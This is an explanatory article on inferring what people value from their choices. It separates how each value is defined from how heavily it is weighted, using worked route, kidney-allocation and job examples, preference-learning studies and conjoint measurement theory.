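# Separating what people value from how they trade values off under scarcity

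## What it means to separate values from their weights

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they choose, such as when a commuter takes the slower of two trains or a reader marks one of two chatbot answers as better. Researchers usually explain such a choice by what each value amounts to in the situation, for instance what would count as comfortable on this journey, and by how much each value counts when the person cannot satisfy all of them at once. The same choice often fits many combinations of the two. This problem arises in consumer economics and transport research, and more recently in work on AI systems that learn human values from behaviour.

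### The weighted sum

Most work on the problem starts from one formula. For an option x and a list of m values, the overall score is

V(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + wₘgₘ(x), or V(x) = Σ wᵢgᵢ(x) for short.

The number gᵢ(x) is option x's score on value i, and the weight wᵢ multiplies that score. The person picks the option with the highest sum of weighted scores.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the parts of this formula. Value labels are names such as efficiency or fairness. A function gives each label its meaning by scoring how far each option promotes that value, and the set of these functions is the grounding. The same label can be grounded in different ways. Fairness, for example, may mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of the workload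 in another. An aggregation function combines an option's scores into a single number, and the resulting ranking of options is the person's value system.

The weighted sum is one possible aggregation function. It allows a large gain on a minor value to make up for a small loss on a major one. A strict priority order does not, because the second value matters only when options tie on the first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that no weight is negative, so nobody in their model wants less of a value, and they accept that the weighted sum restricts the value systems they can describe. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, an earlier paper from the same group (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), defends the restriction as a way to keep the model simple and interpretable. In that paper, the grounding is a set of rankings, one per value, and the numbers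 represent those rankings, just as a traveller can tell which of two trains is more comfortable without assigning numbers to them.

### Two routes

The 2026 paper illustrates the model with a driver who has two routes to a destination. One is a short trip through a congested city centre. The other is a highway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. Efficiency measures the time a trip takes and sustainability measures the fuel it burns, both as negative numbers, so higher is better. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2.

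Suppose efficiency matters twice as much to the driver as sustainability, so the weights are (2, 1). The city route then totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, which has the larger weight.

If we measure efficiency in units a tenth of the size, the efficiency scores become −18 and −21. If we also divide the efficiency weight by 10, the totals are again −5.6 and −5.4. Going by the weights, efficiency was twice as important to the driver as sustainability and is now one fifth as important, yet the driver's choice between any two routes is the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that aggregation functions need careful interpretation because the result depends on the units of the scores.

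Other descriptions fit the same driver equally well. "Sustainability" could cover time on the road as well as fuel, perhaps because the driver thinks of traffic as a burden on the neighbourhood. Its scores would then be the sums of the old efficiency and sustainability scores, −3.8 and −3.3, and weights of (1, 1) would give the same totals as before. A single value, "being a good route", could also replace both, with scores of −5.6 and −5.4.

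| Description of the driver | City scores | Highway scores | Weights | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1.8, −2.0) | (−2.1, −1.2) | (2, 1) | −5.6, −5.4 |
| Efficiency in smaller units | (−18, −2.0) | (−21, −1.2) | (0.2, 1) | −5.6, −5.4 |
| Sustainability includes time | (−1.8, −3.8) | (−2.1, −3.3) | (1, 1) | −5.6, −5.4 |
| One catch-all value | −5.6 | −5.4 | 1 | −5.6, −5.4 |

Two further changes alter the totals without changing any choice. Adding a constant to all the scores on one value shifts every option's total by the same amount. Multiplying all the weights by one positive number changes the totals in proportion without reordering them, so the weights (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) give the same ranking. Many researchers therefore make the weights sum to 1, but this removes only the common factor. The rescaled weights (0.2, 1) become (1/6, 5/6), which are still very different from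 (2/3, 1/3).

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a stricter test of whether a learned grounding is as good as the true one. The two must produce the same rankings when given the same weights, whatever those weights are. They prove that a grounding passes if it differs from the true one only by an added constant for each value and one scale factor common to all values. Scaling values by different factors can fail the test because it changes how the values trade off against each other.

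### What it takes to identify something

Econometricians call this an identification problem. In his survey *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks what a researcher could learn from an unlimited amount of the type of data at hand. Two settings of a model are observationally equivalent if the same data could have come from either. A quantity is identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. Collecting more of the same data cannot fix a failure of identification, because the data are already assumed to be unlimited. Fixing it requires a different type of data or an assumption that rules out some settings.

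The four rows of the table fit the choice between the two routes equally well, so a researcher cannot infer the weights from that choice. As the last row shows, if a researcher sees only one person's overall choices and nothing restricts the grounding, a single catch-all value can explain any consistent ranking. The researcher then cannot determine even how many values the person has.

Once the grounding is fixed, a choice gives some information about the weights. Compared with the city route, the highway loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. A driver who takes the highway must have an efficiency weight less than about 2.67 times the sustainability weight. Weights of (2, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy this, but (3, 1) does not. Lewbel calls this set identification, meaning that the data exclude some values and leave a range. His example is a household survey that records only spending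 on food. If food takes 30 per cent of the average budget, clothing takes between zero and 70 per cent.

Real people are also inconsistent, and the standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of picking x over y depend on the gap between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(x) − V(y)))

Equal scores give each option a probability of one half, and the higher-scoring option's probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. With the highway's lead of 0.2, the driver takes it about 55 per cent of the time. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula fixes the scores only up to an added constant, because it uses only their differences. They also prove that when real comparisons do not follow the formula, fitting it to enough data returns the closest choice probabilities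 it can express. Getting scores from the procedure is therefore not evidence for the formula, though a good fit is some evidence.

Frequencies are more informative than single choices. With the grounding again held fixed, a researcher who knows that the driver takes the highway 55 per cent of the time knows that 0.8 times the sustainability weight minus 0.3 times the efficiency weight equals 0.2, which is one equation in two unknowns. In a second pair, one route might gain 0.5 on efficiency and lose 0.5 on sustainability. If the driver takes that route 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.5, the two equations have one solution, a weight of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability. A second pair with the same proportions of gain and loss as the first would have given no new information about the weights.

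This calculation assumes that the grounding is known and that the randomness of choice is fixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the randomness can vary too, scores and randomness can grow together without changing any probability. Scores are even less constrained in looser models, such as the one in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which allows for limited attention and a default leaning towards one option in each pair. If those defaults are unrestricted, any scores can fit the observed frequencies.

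### Conventions and trade-offs

The data don't determine the units, so researchers usually fix them by normalisation. In decision analysis, a common convention is to score the worst available outcome on each value as 0 and the best as 1. The city route then scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, and the highway scores the reverse. To keep the driver's choices the same, each weight must be multiplied by the range between the worst and best original scores. The efficiency weight changes from 2 to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the sustainability weight from 1 to 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so sustainability now has the larger weight. Adding a third, very slow route with an original efficiency score of −3.3 widens the efficiency range to 1.5 and raises the efficiency weight to 2 × 1.5 = 3.0, even though the driver has not changed.

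People do not follow this arithmetic when they state weights themselves. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which people gave weights in three ways. When participants rated the importance of each attribute directly, the range of outcomes did not affect their weights. The range did affect their weights, though by less than the theory requires, when they made trade-offs or used swing weighting, which means judging how much the move from the worst outcome to the best one matters. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of the analysis. A statement that efficiency is "very important" may therefore not correspond to any weight in the model.

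Trade-offs are more robust than weights because they don't depend on the units used for scoring. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. Suppose one original point of efficiency stands for ten minutes and one point of sustainability for a litre of fuel. The driver with weights (2, 1) would then give up ten minutes to save two litres, whatever units are used. In general, the rate at which someone exchanges time for fuel depends on each weight multiplied by the slope of the corresponding score. Choices provide evidence about that product, but dividing it into a weight and a grounding requires more than the choices themselves.

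### What scarcity adds

Trade-offs appear only when people cannot have everything. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) defines economics as the study of how people behave when they have several ends but limited time and means, which have alternative uses. Someone who wants bread and sleep but lacks the time to have all they want of both must leave at least one want partly unsatisfied. Limited means alone do not create a trade-off. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if people could neither exchange it nor store it, they could not economise on it.

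Robbins's point also follows from the weighted sum. If a new road were as fast as the city route and as clean as the highway, with scores of −1.8 and −1.2, every driver with positive weights would take it, whether the weights were (2, 1) or (1, 50). The researcher would learn nothing about the drivers' relative weights, because those can be inferred only from choices between options that are better on one value and worse on another. Scarcity does not settle the grounding, however, because all four descriptions in the table are of a choice between the same two roads.

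Robbins added that the relative values people place on goods shift when either their ends or their means change. A changed trade-off is therefore weak evidence that a weight has changed. An exhausted person will give up more for an extra hour of sleep than a rested one, but both may put the same weight on rest if the first hours of sleep add more to the score than later ones.

### Why the separation matters

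The separation matters for predicting choices when conditions change. It hardly matters under the same conditions, since observationally equivalent descriptions then give the same forecast. Suppose two drivers both take the highway, one with weights (2, 1) and the other with weights (1, 1). Congestion then eases, and the city route's sustainability score improves from −2.0 to −1.6. The first driver switches to the city route, which now totals −5.2 against the highway's −5.4. The second stays on the highway, which totals −3.3 against the city route's −3.4. The catch-all value gives no forecast until someone works out how "being a good route" depends on fuel. Changing the units doesn't affect the forecast as long as weights and scores are converted together, but someone who applies the weights (0.2, 1) to scores in the original units will wrongly expect the first driver to stay on the highway.

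Comparing weights between people also requires that they mean roughly the same thing by each value. Two drivers can make identical choices when one has weights of (2, 1) on efficiency and sustainability and takes sustainability to mean fuel, while the other has weights of (1, 1) and includes time in sustainability. Their route choices cannot show which of them cares more about sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a grounding that the whole group roughly shares, partly because it makes different people's weights comparable. They say this need not hold in general, but point to medicine, with values such as autonomy, as an area where societies have largely agreed on meanings. Lewbel's test for normalisations also applies here, since it lets a convention be chosen freely if the researcher's answer does not depend on it. The units of efficiency can be chosen freely for ranking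 routes, but not for deciding whether one driver values efficiency more than another.

Separating values from their weights also helps identify what people disagree about. Suppose two nurses disagree over a rota. One covered extra shifts last month and wants fewer now, while the other wants equal hours. Both may give fairness heavy weight but define it differently, the first as give and take and the second as an equal workload. An observer who assumes that fairness can only mean equal hours will wrongly conclude that the first nurse cares less about it. If both nurses instead meant equal hours but disagreed about how much fairness should count against continuity of care for patients, their dispute would be about weights. Agreeing on a definition of fairness might settle the first dispute but not the second.

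One way to tell the cases apart is to ask about one value at a time, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require such answers in addition to overall choices. The driver says the city route is more efficient, which rules out a description that labels the catch-all scores "efficiency", because those scores rank the highway first. Asking which route is more sustainable does not rule out the reading of sustainability that includes time, because the highway ranks first with or without time. Asking the same question about two routes with equal fuel use but different travel times would show whether time is included. These rankings still don't fix the units of each value, so their method also needs to know how much better one route is than another on each value.

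## Choosing which patient receives a kidney

A kidney can go to only one patient, so any rule for allocating kidneys puts some patients ahead of others. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets tie for the most transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) asked members of the public which patients should come first and used their answers to break these ties.

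### From answers to scores

To decide which patient attributes to include, the researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to name four that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Respondents listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. They listed health linked to behaviour, such as diet or drug use, 53 times as something to consider, other aspects of health 44 times and dependants 18 times, so the researchers kept age and the two health attributes. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

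They then gave each attribute two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These levels combine into eight profiles, which form 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should receive the kidney in each pair, producing 8,092 choices.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
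|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

In this version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the top score to 1. The second profile scores 0.236, so the top profile has an 81 per cent chance of being picked over it, since 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 0.81.

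Taking logarithms turns the scores back into the totals V(x) of the weighted sum. When profiles differ only in age, being 30 rather than 70 adds between 2.2 and 2.7 to the total, with an average of about 2.4. Rare drinking adds about 2.0, and the absence of cancer adds about 1.2. These amounts vary little from pair to pair, so a weighted sum describes the pooled answers fairly well. The pooled ranking doesn't give age strict priority, because the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranks above the 30-year-old with both problems. Individual respondents may still not have made trade-offs, since a mixture of people with different strict priorities could produce the same ranking.

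The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order. Each person answered each pair once, so the scores mostly reflect how many people agreed rather than how strongly they felt. A preference that everyone holds weakly can produce a larger gap in scores than one that two thirds of people hold strongly. Freedman and colleagues warn that although the top profile's score is more than four times as high as the second's, saving a patient with the top profile is not necessarily four times as important.

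Freedman and colleagues tested the scores in 20 five-year simulations of an exchange. The algorithm matched about 62 per cent of all patient–donor pairs with or without the scores. Each profile had roughly the same chance of a match without them, but when they were used, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Most of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The matches hardly changed, so breaking ties required the right ranking but not accurate weights. Accurate weights would matter for deciding whether one high-ranked patient outweighs two low-ranked ones. The researchers did not use the scores for such decisions, because no respondent had compared groups of different sizes.

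### Two meanings of "age"

The scores show that respondents favoured the younger patient, but not why. One respondent may think that a younger patient will gain more years of life from the kidney. Another may think that a 70-year-old has already had a fair share of life and a 30-year-old has not. A third may imagine that the 30-year-old has small children. The survey did not mention life expectancy or dependants, so respondents had to fill in these details themselves.

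Suppose that respondents expect a 30-year-old to gain 20 years from a transplant and a 70-year-old to gain 5. We can then ground "age" in two ways:

- **Years gained:** the score is (years gained − 5) / 15.
- **Fair share:** the score is (70 − age) / 40.

Both formulas give every 30-year-old in the study a score of 1 and every 70-year-old a score of 0. With a weight of 2.4 on age and the same weights on drinking and health, they predict the same probability for each of the 28 pairs. Asking more people would not help distinguish the formulas, because the study already included every possible pair of its eight profiles.

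The two groundings lead to different conclusions when a 30-year-old would gain only 2 years from a kidney, because their body is likely to reject it, and an otherwise similar 70-year-old would gain 5.

| Patient | Years-gained score | Fair-share score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years old, gains 20 years | 1 | 1 |
| 70 years old, gains 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 30 years old, gains 2 years | −0.2 | 1 |

Under the years-gained grounding, the younger patient trails by 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 and has a 38 per cent chance of getting the kidney. Under the fair-share grounding, the younger patient leads by 2.4 and has a 92 per cent chance. An algorithm that used the wrong grounding would therefore often choose the wrong patient, even though it fit the survey perfectly.

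The choice of grounding for age also affects the weight on health. If respondents believe that skin cancer in remission takes 3 years off the gain from a transplant, the years-gained score falls by 0.2 for patients with cancer. This accounts for 0.48 of the 1.2 that a patient loses for having cancer, leaving 0.72 for health. Under the fair-share grounding, cancer has no effect on the age score, so the whole 1.2 is due to health.

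A survey can separate these readings by varying age and years gained independently. The patient profiles in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) listed the years a patient would gain and the number of dependants as separate attributes but left out the patient's age, so the answers cannot show whether people also care about a fair share of life.

Another option is to ask people to compare whole allocation systems instead of individual patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, argue that questions about patient A and patient B confuse means with ends. In their study of heart transplants, they asked people to compare the systems' results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. Someone who favours the young only because they live longer can express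 this through the results, without mentioning age. But the approach still requires a definition of equity, which might include a fair share of life.

Participants could also explain their answers. Zilberstein and colleagues found that language models given these explanations predicted choices no better than a weighted sum did. This supports the weighted sum as a predictor, but explanations may still help to find the grounding, which accurate prediction doesn't require.

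### How people interpret the attributes

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. The participants discussed which attributes matter, chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Eight used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, which is close to judging a transplant by the years of life it would add.

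Other attributes had several meanings too. Some participants took a long time on the waiting list as a sign of urgent need, some took it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. Past heavy drinking made some participants doubt that the patient would look after a new kidney, while others saw it as a reason to hold the patient responsible. The drinking attribute in the 2020 survey allows both readings, and they lead to different judgments about a patient who drank heavily but has completed treatment for addiction.

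Participants also disagreed about how the amount of an attribute matters. Three cared only whether a patient had any dependants, and one explained that losing a parent is terrible whether one child or two are affected. For another participant, the value of extra years depended on the patient's family, because ten more years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so a single weight per dependant or per year would misdescribe how they decided.

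Some of these rules can be seen from people's choices alone. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fits a model that learns a curve for each attribute and adds up the results. For one person in the data from Boerstler and colleagues, the curve for dependants rises steeply between zero and one and much less between one and two. Extra decades of life matter to this person only when the patient has no dependants.

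The curves show the shape of a grounding but do not separate the grounding from its weight. Accuracy also gives little reason to prefer the curves. Across participants, the model predicted about 90 per cent of new choices, while ordinary logistic regression, with one fixed weight per attribute, predicted 89 to 90 per cent. The model's advantage was clearer for simulated people who followed known threshold rules, where it predicted 89 per cent of choices and logistic regression predicted 85 per cent.

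Four of the interviewees changed their minds about an attribute while discussing it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but began to count them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. A model fitted to the choices would assign a higher weight to working hours, although the person may only have connected the attribute to a value they already held.

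### Whether people repeat their choices

Boerstler and colleagues tested how often people give the same answer when they see the same pair of patients again. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. Among the 52 people analysed in the larger of two studies, average stability was at least 99 per cent on three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent on three hard ones.

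The easy pairs contain little information about weights. In two of them, one patient was at least as good as the other on every attribute. In the third, the other patient's only advantage was expected working hours, which most interviewees dismissed as irrelevant. Weights affect the outcome mainly in the hard pairs, which are the ones where people changed their answers.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On one hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Answers were more stable when a person's estimated scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 on the hard pairs. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if the weights never change, because its choices are most random when the scores are close.

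To test whether the weights themselves changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person matched on 80 per cent of pairs, against 73 per cent for models of different people. The researchers also simulated respondents who always followed one strict order of priorities, and predictions from models of the same simulated respondent matched on 89 per cent. They take the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But a real person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also fall below 89 per cent, because the simulated respondents never choose at random.

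*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when some attributes favoured one patient and some the other. Agreement between models fitted to different sessions fell as the sessions got further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

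The researchers divided the 404 people by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Among the 153 who were unstable on both, the importance of the attributes shifted a great deal, and one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the stable group.

Keswani and colleagues point out that people who rely on fewer attributes may be tired or may have reached a considered view, and that their choices do not show which. Choices also do not show whether a person's weights or groundings have changed. If waiting time starts to matter less to someone, they may care less about urgency, or they may have stopped seeing a long wait as a sign of urgency.

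### Whether fixed weights exist

These studies assume that people have weights, even if the weights change. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject this assumption in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. They call two values incommensurable if no common scale exists for comparing them. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no fact about whether the first candidate's lead of 22 in research outweighs the second's lead of 3 in teaching. If the university considers only these two candidates, it has to decide based on either research or teaching. On this view, people rely on rankings and simple rules, and some inconsistency is unavoidable.

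Walasek and Brown limit their argument to everyday choices, such as those between cameras, flats or jobs, but it could extend to kidney allocation. The interviews partly support it. Eight of the 20 participants settled hard cases by a single prominent attribute, while four added up points for each patient, much as in a weighted sum. Many said that assigning weights came closest to their own method, but they could say only which attributes weighed more, not by how much.

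The philosopher Ruth Chang is less sceptical in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. Suppose someone judges that neither of two patients has the stronger claim to a kidney. If the claims were exactly equal, a slightly longer life expectancy for one patient would make that patient's claim stronger. If the person still judges that neither claim is stronger after this change, the two were not equal to begin with. A sceptic can reply that the person failed to notice a small difference.

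A weighted sum can represent parity, but only with more than one set of weights. In *Value Relations* (2008), Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity in terms of the preference orderings a person could reasonably hold. One option is better than another if every such ordering ranks it higher, and two options are on a par if some orderings favour one and some favour the other. In the weighted sum, each ordering can come from a different admissible set of weights.

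Suppose someone considers it reasonable to give a year of life gained between one and three times the weight of a year on the waiting list. Patient A has waited 4 years less than patient B but would gain 2 more years of life. A's advantage in total score then lies between 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the patients are on a par. If A would gain another half-year, the range becomes −1.5 to 3.5, and they are still on a par. A has the stronger claim under every admissible weighting only if A's extra gain exceeds 4 years, and B has it only if that gain is below 1 year and 4 months.

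Dividing the 4-year difference in waiting time by each of these two thresholds gives the ends of the range of weights, 4 / 4 = 1 and 4 / 1⅓ = 3. A researcher who knows the grounding and can find the thresholds can therefore recover the whole range, so incommensurability does not rule out identification. If values are as incommensurable as Walasek and Brown suggest, every weighting is admissible and no gain in years could make up for a shorter wait.

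The thresholds are hard to find when a survey forces people to choose. A person who picks one of their admissible weightings at random each time will be consistent on clear cases and inconsistent on close ones, but so will a person who applies a single weighting with some noise. The results from Boerstler and colleagues fit both explanations. Letting people answer that neither patient has the stronger claim would help distinguish the two.

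A range of admissible weights also differs from a range that reflects a lack of data. One of Zilberstein and colleagues' methods starts with all possible weights and discards those that conflict with each new answer. It assumes every person has one true weighting, so the remaining range shrinks as answers accumulate. For someone with several admissible weightings, this method could settle on an arbitrary one or eliminate every weighting because none fits all the answers.

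## Comparing jobs and cars: what exact trade-off answers reveal

Part of the difficulty with the kidney surveys was that respondents wavered and chose among only a few kinds of patient. Suppose instead that a person can answer any number of trade-off questions exactly. Each question describes two options with one number left blank, and the person fills in the number that would make the options equally good. Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of what such answers determine. Debreu developed it in economics in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed it in psychology in 1964. The standard account is the 1971 textbook *Foundations of Measurement* by David Krantz, Luce and two colleagues.

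A person might compare jobs by yearly salary, from €30,000 to €50,000, and by length of commute, from 0 to 60 minutes. If each extra €1,000 adds 0.1 to a job's total score and each extra minute subtracts 0.05, the person would give up €500 of yearly salary to shorten the commute by a minute. The researcher has to work out these figures from the person's answers.

### Measuring salary in minutes

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* compares the method to measuring a rod by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Preferences have no standard rod, so the researcher uses a step on one attribute as the unit for measuring the other. Here the step is a cut in the commute from 60 minutes to 50. The researcher asks what salary would make up for losing that cut, then repeats the question starting from that salary.

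| Job with a 50-minute commute | Equally good salary with a 60-minute commute |
|---|---|
| €30,000 | €35,000 |
| €35,000 | €40,000 |
| €40,000 | €45,000 |
| €45,000 | €50,000 |

Each rise in salary makes up for the same ten minutes, so all four rises are worth the same to this person. The salaries from €30,000 to €50,000 therefore form a standard sequence, and the researcher can score them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The steps are also equal in euros only because the example is linear. A person who cares less about extra money as pay rises might answer €35,000, €41,000 and €49,000, and the researcher would learn the shape of that person's value curve for salary without having to assume it.

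The researcher can now use a step in salary to measure the commute, by asking what commute at €30,000 would be as good as 50 minutes at €35,000. The person says 40 minutes. Similar questions give 30, 20, 10 and 0 minutes. The whole range of commutes is therefore worth six steps, and the whole range of salaries is worth four. Starting from a five-minute cut in the commute would give a finer scale.

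Bouyssou and Pirlot say that analysts seldom use the procedure in practice. People have to compare imaginary options, and they are less sure of whether two options are equally good than of which one they prefer. Early mistakes also affect later answers. If the person first says €36,000 instead of €35,000 and makes no further mistakes, every later salary in the sequence is €1,000 too high, and the salary step used to measure the commute is a fifth too large.

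### When the scores add up

The scores are useful only if adding them ranks every job as the person would, including jobs they never compared. Besides having no cycles, the person's ranking must meet further conditions. One is independence, which means that a feature two options share does not affect the choice between them. If the person prefers €40,000 to €35,000 with a short commute, they must also prefer it with a long one. People who like red wine with beef and white wine with fish violate independence, because their choice of wine depends on the main course. Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor list of attributes. Adding an attribute for how well the wine suits the food might restore independence, so whether it holds depends partly on how the researcher divides what the person cares about into attributes.

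With only two attributes, the preferences must also satisfy a cancellation condition, named after the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen. Suppose the person gives these two answers:

- €30,000 with a 40-minute commute is as good as €40,000 with 60 minutes.
- €35,000 with a 60-minute commute is as good as €30,000 with 50 minutes.

If totals are sums, we can add the two equations and cancel the scores for €30,000 and for 60 minutes, which appear on both sides. A job with €35,000 and a 40-minute commute must then be as good as one with €40,000 and a 50-minute commute. The person in the example agrees, since both jobs total 1.5. If someone disagreed, no sum could represent their preferences, however the researcher scored salary and commuting. When three or more attributes matter, the researcher can drop this condition, because independence then also covers combinations of attributes and is enough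 by itself.

The trade-off questions must also have answers, which is why solvability is needed. If one salary makes a job better than another job and a lower salary makes it worse, some salary in between must make the two equally good, and the same holds for commutes. Solvability does not require that money can make up for everything. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm may hold that no profit would justify selling cocaine. A person who gives the commute strict priority violates solvability. Compared with a job at €30,000 and 50 minutes, a job at €40,000 is better with a 50-minute commute and worse with any longer one, so no commute makes them equal. The last condition, called Archimedean, requires that a standard sequence eventually pass any level between its start and the best available, so no salary is infinitely better than another.

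When these conditions hold, there are functions u₁ and u₂ such that V = u₁(salary) + u₂(commute) ranks all the jobs as the person does. Researchers can test independence and cancellation by asking more questions, and the answers can show that a person's preferences are not additive.

### The product of weight and grounding

Bouyssou and Pirlot also state that if the functions uᵢ fit the preferences, the others that fit are exactly those of the form a·uᵢ + bᵢ, where a is one positive number for all attributes and each attribute has its own constant bᵢ. The choice of first step sets a, so starting with a five-minute cut would double every score. The constants bᵢ set where each scale starts. The researcher cannot double the salary scores alone, because a €5,000 rise would then count for more than the ten minutes it exactly offsets.

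In the weighted sum from the first section, each uᵢ is the product wᵢgᵢ of a weight and a grounding. The theorem determines this product, up to a and bᵢ, but not the weight and grounding separately, since a larger weight can still offset smaller scores. Further trade-off questions would not help, because the theorem already assumes exact answers to all of them.

One attribute can also serve several values. The 0.1 might consist of 0.06 for financial security and 0.04 for status, or security might account for all of it. The answers show only the sum. To measure each share, a researcher would need options that affect one value but not the other, such as a pay rise that nobody else will hear about.

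Analysts who want weights must add a convention, such as the scores from 0 to 1 used earlier for the two routes. If the weights also sum to 1, each is the attribute's share of the total value of all the ranges. The salary range is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the commuting range 60 × 0.05 = 3, so the weights are 2/5 = 0.4 and 3/5 = 0.6. Adding a job at €70,000 raises the value of the salary range to 40 × 0.1 = 4 and changes the weights to 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Salary now has the larger weight, although the person would still trade €500 for a minute of commuting and ranks all the earlier jobs as before.

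A person can even decide without using any weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who chooses among five offices by a method called even swaps. For example, the consultant judges that a commute five minutes longer would be just acceptable if 8 per cent more of the clients lived nearby. The consultant then replaces one office with an imaginary version that has both changes and is equally good. The remaining offices now have the same commuting time, so the consultant can ignore commuting time. After a few more swaps, only two offices are left, and one is better on everything that still differs. The method uses the same trade-offs as conjoint measurement, but the consultant has to start again when a new office comes on the market.

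### If the person only chooses

Plain choices between jobs are less informative than exact trade-offs, even when the person makes no mistakes. Suppose there are three salaries and two commutes, and the person ranks all six combinations from best to worst:

1. high salary, short commute
2. middle salary, short commute
3. high salary, long commute
4. low salary, short commute
5. middle salary, long commute
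6. low salary, long commute

In an example with this structure, Bouyssou and Pirlot score the three salaries 3, 1 and 0 and the two commutes 3 and 0.5. Raising the middle salary's score from 1 to 2 leaves the ranking of the six jobs unchanged, although no change of units turns one set of scores into the other. With the other scores held fixed, any middle score between 0.5 and 2.5 gives the same ranking. If the scores for salary and commute are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ranking implies only that the weight on salary lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Both the shape of the grounding and the weight therefore remain uncertain, and asking about the same six jobs again cannot settle either.

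With a finite set of options, the answers determine the scores as fully as in the theorem only in some cases, which *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies. In other cases, an analyst has to choose among the functions that fit the answers. Ghaderi and Kadziński (2019), in *Accounting for Structural Patterns in Construction of Value Functions*, turn every choice into an inequality between total scores and describe all the functions that satisfy the inequalities. A common rule then picks the function that makes the smallest score difference between a preferred option and its alternative as large as possible, though nothing about the person makes that function the true one.

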